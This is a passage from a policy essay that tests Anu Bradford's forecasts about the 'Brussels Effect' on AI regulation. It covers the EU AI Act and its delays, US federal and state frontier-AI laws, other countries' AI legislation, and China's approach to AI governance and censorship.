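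The Brussels Effect should be most likely for the general-purpose rules, because they are already in force and apply to the models that are hardest to split into regional versions. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. It covers transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the French company Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, which binds every provider on the EU market.

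Bradford saw the signatures as a hopeful sign. In an August 2025 New York Times opinion article, reprinted in the Salt Lake Tribune as *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him* (2025), she argued that signing could help companies build trust with users and "streamline their policies around the world". But she forecast only that the Brussels Effect "could at least partly hold" for AI.

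There is little evidence so far that signing the code changed what companies do worldwide. Safety tests are the most likely exception, because a developer that tests a model before release has tested it for every market. But several signatories were publishing safety policies and testing their models before the code existed, so it is hard to say how much the EU added.

The training data summary is a better test because it is a specific new requirement of the Act and anyone in the world can read it. Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* reports that some companies had published only a paragraph or two about their data, far less than the law requires. The Commission did not yet have the power to enforce the requirement. The article also questions whether some large developers are willing to keep the commitments they made by signing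 the code. Companies that do so little to comply in Europe have little European practice to extend to other countries.

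## Have governments moved as the essay expected?

Laws are public, so Bradford's forecasts about governments are easier to check than her forecast about companies. The boldest was that the United States might abandon its hands-off approach and move closer to the EU.

For a time, the US seemed to be moving as the essay expected. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. But the order did not propose any federal legislation, as Mok notes, and a later president could cancel it alone. Donald Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His AI Action Plan, released that July, aimed to beat China by removing rules at home and exporting American AI to allies.

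The administration also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ban on state AI laws, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, one attempt at a compromise. By late September 2026, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned the technology's electricity costs.

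That month the White House asked other governments to hold back on AI regulation too. Stan (2026) reports in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, launched the "Carolina Principles" at a G20 meeting. The principles urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. At the federal level, the US has so far moved away from the EU's approach.

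### Bradford's three reasons

Bradford's first reason, growing support for regulation at home, has held up best. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). In November the Democrats won both houses, and they take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. It added that AI did not seem to decide many votes, so the result is not much of a mandate. American support for regulating AI also does not necessarily extend to European rules.

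Bradford also thought that the US might prefer writing rules with the EU to letting the EU regulate American companies on its own. Instead, the American government responded to EU regulation with threats. The Signal's *‘Dependencies have become liabilities’* (2026) recounts how the EU fined X €120 million in December 2025, the US trade representative threatened to use "every tool at its disposal", and the State Department imposed visa sanctions on five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the EU's law on online platforms. Bradford says in the article that American technology companies enlisted the White House because they could not bend European rules by themselves. Most of this dispute was about platforms, though Vice President Vance had also called the AI Act "excessive".

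Worry about China, the third reason, has mostly worked against regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* says Washington's instinct is to resist regulation in order to protect American competitiveness. It disagrees with that instinct, arguing that keeping American technology out of China's hands would give the US room to regulate at home. Bradford had conceded in her essay that rivalry with China might persuade Washington to leave AI unconstrained. Events since 2025 fit that concession much better than her forecast.

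### Did the American states copy the EU?

State governments have done more. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to. Three states now have laws on the developers of the most capable models:

- **California:** SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
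- **New York:** the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.
- **Illinois:** SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

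These duties resemble those in the EU's code of practice, but the details suggest they developed largely independently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act. The comparison found that SB 53's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the EU regime. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, while the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the EU code or SB 53 existed, large developers had also promised to publish safety frameworks. California seems to have turned American ideas and the companies' own promises into law.

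Colorado is a more likely example of European influence because its 2024 law sorts AI systems by risk, but the state delayed the law's start date in 2025.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argues that the differences between the EU and the US "are not so big" in practice. In her view, Europe regulates in advance, while the US reaches similar protections through courts and state laws. Stan tests this against a settlement in which Meta agreed to limit teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook. That case is about social media, so the state laws on AI developers are better evidence for Virkkunen's claim. Those laws support Bradford's forecast that the US would embrace regulation, but not her forecast that it would align with the EU.

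### What the EU postponed and what it kept

Bradford expected the EU to finish the AI Act by the end of 2023. Negotiators reached a political agreement that December, and the Act became law in 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI then postponed the main duties for high-risk AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The delay also exempts more systems. As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model without taking on the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Companies now have 16 more months to bring such systems to market.

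The Omnibus does more than postpone duties, although Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* calls postponement its "only real purpose". It bans AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent. It gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, sole authority over many systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, and powers to inspect premises and impose fines. Lawmakers also rejected two of the Commission's softer proposals. They kept, in weaker form, companies' duty to support AI literacy among their staff, and they set fixed start dates for the high-risk duties instead of a flexible one.

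The chapter on general-purpose models remains in force. On 1 September 2026 the Commission sent its first requests for information under the Act to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright. The EU has slowed down on high-risk systems while starting to enforce its rules on models. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only buy time. If so, the EU is still a strict regulator on paper.

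The timing of the EU law matters more to Bradford's forecasts than its text. A government looking for a model to copy in 2026 will find that no company has yet had to follow the law's longest list of duties. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) warned in January that postponement would weaken the EU's ability to set global standards.

It is hard to say how much American pressure contributed to the delay. The Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the availability of technical standards, which suggests that companies and regulators were not ready. European worries about competitiveness also mattered, and CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* cites a "Washington Pull" as well. The American reaction shows how little the EU gained from the proposal. When the Commission presented its wider package of digital changes in November 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick,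 dismissed it and made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depend on further changes, as ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus* reports.

### Australia, Brazil, Canada and South Korea

Bradford named four countries that were already moving towards European digital rules. Only South Korea has since passed a general AI law.

| Country | What happened to AI legislation | Similarity to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
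| Australia | The government considered mandatory rules for high-risk uses, then dropped them in December 2025 and relied on existing laws | Little |
| Brazil | The Senate passed a bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house | Close in structure, with tiers of risk |
| Canada | A 2022 bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister prorogued Parliament | Close, but it never became law |
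| South Korea | Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026 | Similar concepts, much lighter duties |

Bradford has called South Korea's law "a version of the A.I. Act". Anda Bologa, who studied the Act's influence for the think tank CEPA, disagrees. The Korean law borrows the European language of risk and transparency, but it does not require outside audits before a product goes on sale or ban any practices outright. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, compared with up to 7% of worldwide turnover in the EU. The law also comes with tax breaks and research funds for Korean AI companies. South Korea seems to have learned from the EU, but a company that met only the Korean requirements would fall well short of the European ones.

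Brazil is the best remaining case for the forecast, though Bologa notes that industry had already weakened some of the high-risk provisions. She treats Canada's bill as still under discussion, but it had already lapsed. She also found that Peru was copying parts of the AI Act, while the UK, Japan, Singapore and New Zealand had chosen lighter approaches. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but this is weak evidence that the EU persuaded it, because Norway belongs to the EU's single market and adopts most of its rules. Bradford's remark that some governments would opt for "U.S.-style voluntary guidance" has proved more accurate than her list of four.

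Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

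Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments agree much more on the form of regulation than on its force. Their study does not cover rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, so it cannot show how many governments have copied that part of the AI Act. But it is evidence against the idea that democracies are adopting the EU's rules for models. Many governments now discuss the same problems as the EU, but few place legal duties on the companies that build the models.

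### Why so few copies?

Bologa's explanation is that the AI Act is complicated and makes companies pay for audits and documentation before they can sell their products. Countries also have less incentive to copy it than they had to copy the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Countries that matched the GDPR could hope for easier transfers of personal data from Europe, but the AI Act offers no comparable reward.

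In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) offers an alternative to the Brussels Effect based on "experimentalist governance", a theory about how separate governments deal with a shared problem when nobody knows which policies work. Each government tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems useful. On this view, the AI Act is one experiment among several, and the EU should expect to learn from other countries as well as teach them. Crum thinks this suits AI because its risks are much less certain than those of earlier digital technologies, and the Act leaves a lot to later standards and procedures.

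South Korea's selective borrowing and the EU's revision of its own law before the main duties applied both fit this account well. US-EU relations fit it less well. Experimentalism depends on governments sharing broad goals and comparing results, but the Trump administration has used tariffs and visa sanctions to discourage European rules. The theory is also hard to disprove, since almost any pattern of partial copying would fit it.

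Similar laws may not reflect European influence. The University of Southampton's *Trump’s EU foreign policy, implicated scholarship and the ‘Brussels Effect’* argues that EU regulation may simply suit other countries' interests better than American laissez-faire does. This is close to Huq's point that governments can lose faith in the American model without wanting to copy Europe.

### Did Chinese censorship hold back AI?

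Bradford suggested that generative AI might make authoritarian governments doubt China's approach, since censorship was part of the reason China trailed the US. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones on many tests. Crum reports that its success greatly increased Chinese confidence. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese, though they were still some months behind the strongest American models.

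Censorship is not necessarily the cause of that remaining gap, because the US has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo rather than money. In *Navigating Tech Sovereignty in a Fractured World* (2026), an interview with the Capgemini Research Institute, Bradford says that chip restrictions can also push China to innovate around them and that Chinese developers have become good at using less capital and energy. The controls may therefore have both slowed Chinese companies and made them more efficient.

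There is some evidence about the effect of censorship on its own. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer political questions that the original avoided, and reported that its scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. This suggests that developers can add much of the censorship late in training, with little effect on a model's other abilities. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism Bradford proposed, that censorship limits the data available for training. The French company Mistral has had a free internet and no American chip embargo, yet Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. Data restrictions may still hinder Chinese developers somewhat, but they have not prevented that lead.

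China's final rules were also less strict than the draft Bradford described. Issued in July 2023, they applied only to services offered to the public in China and exempted research and development. A government can censor what chatbots tell its citizens while leaving developers a lot of freedom to build them. The authoritarian governments that admired this combination in 2023 now have more reason to do so.

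### China's influence abroad

In July 2025, three days after Trump's AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang announced a 13-point plan for global AI governance. Mok contrasts its language of sharing technology with the "America First" tone of the American plan. The Chinese plan gives a large role to the United Nations, where governments have more say than companies or civil society. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* reports that dozens of countries sent representatives to a governance meeting at China's main AI conference in July 2026, and that China and 28 other countries founded a new international body there.

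China still has no general AI law. The State Council listed one in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

Bradford's firmest forecast was that the US and the EU would struggle to curb demand for Chinese surveillance technology. The best evidence on that demand predates the essay. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Their imports of American AI showed no such pattern. This supports Bradford's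 premise that the demand comes from governments that want political control, which are unlikely to stop buying because Washington or Brussels objects. But the forecast also assumed that the US and the EU would try to reduce the trade, and they have since spent much of their effort on disputes with each other.

### How Bradford's views have changed

In her August 2025 opinion article, reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune, Bradford called the American retreat from AI governance "a blow" but also an opportunity for Europe to lead. She described Trump's approach as an exception among large democracies and again listed Australia, Brazil and Canada among the countries working on AI laws. The 2023 essay had presented China as evidence that strict control holds back innovation, but the article pointed out that "even China" has binding AI rules and does not seem to regard them as an obstacle. The two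 positions are compatible if censorship harms innovation more than safety rules do, but Bradford does not make that argument explicitly.

By March 2026 Bradford was much less confident about Europe. She told the Capgemini Research Institute that the "high-water mark" of the EU's regulatory leadership had passed, and worried that revising the AI Act so soon would damage its credibility while other governments were drafting their own laws. She also said that "everyone is playing Beijing's game now", with all three powers moving towards the state-driven model, and cited American chip subsidies, export restrictions and government stakes in companies.

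These examples are mostly about industrial policy and national security. But Euronews' *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026) still described "sharply different approaches" to AI rules in October, and Bradford accepts that the US remains reluctant to regulate AI. Governments can all do more to build and protect their technology industries and still disagree about what those industries owe the public.

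In Carnegie Europe's 2026 podcast *Can Europe Rival the United States and China?*, Bradford admitted that when writing either book she could not have predicted how far the politicisation of EU rules might erode Europe's freedom to regulate. Trump had tied those rules to tariffs and security guarantees. As early as 2012, she had argued that other countries could do little to restrain the EU's regulatory power. She now thinks they can restrain it, but she advises Europe to resist because American technology companies earn 20 to 25% of their revenue there and each concession invites further demands.
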